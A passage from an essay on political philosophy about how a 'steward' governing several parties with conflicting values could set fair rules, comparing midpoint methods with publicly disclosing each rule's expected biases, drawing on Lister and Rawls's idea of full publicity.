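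Splitting gains nothing under the second method. If the four parties became forty, the answer would still be 30%, because only the two extremes matter. The steward wouldn't need to count people either, though this means a handful of fanatics could have the same effect as a billion moderates. Exaggeration also works very well. If the fifth party claimed to want 90%, the answer would move to 50%, which is what it actually wanted.

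The method also assumes that 20 points matter equally to everyone, so it needs a comparison scale. Lister says of his own version that policies that protect basic rights will not and should not be equally far from every view. The steward would have to decide which complaints to ignore before looking for the largest one, as it did when it excluded some views from equal treatment.

The other alternative is to admit that every rule is biased and say how. With each rule, the steward would publish which value systems it expects the rule to help or hinder, and what it could have done instead. For the moratorium, the steward could report that the rule helps expansionists and preservationists equally compared with unregulated settlement, but helps expansionists at the preservationists' expense compared with equal division. The steward wouldn't have to choose between the two baselines, which is a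 considerable advantage over trying to equalise the effects.

Rawls set a more ambitious standard, which he called "full publicity". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains it, citizens know that others accept the same principles of justice, share the general beliefs that support those principles, and can find the full justification if they want it. The parties under a steward may never share those beliefs, but they could still have access to the steward's reasons and forecasts. Preservationists who knew that a rule disadvantaged them could ask for a different one or prepare their supporters for its effects.

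Disclosure doesn't limit the bias, though. A steward could announce that all its rules favoured expansionists, enforce them, and still comply fully with the disclosure requirement. It could also leave out effects it didn't want to disclose. The treaty could let each party add its own estimate to every entry, and could require the steward to explain why it rejected any alternative that the affected party thought less harmful. If the treaty also required rules to be renewed, preservationists could use this record when a rule came up for renewal.
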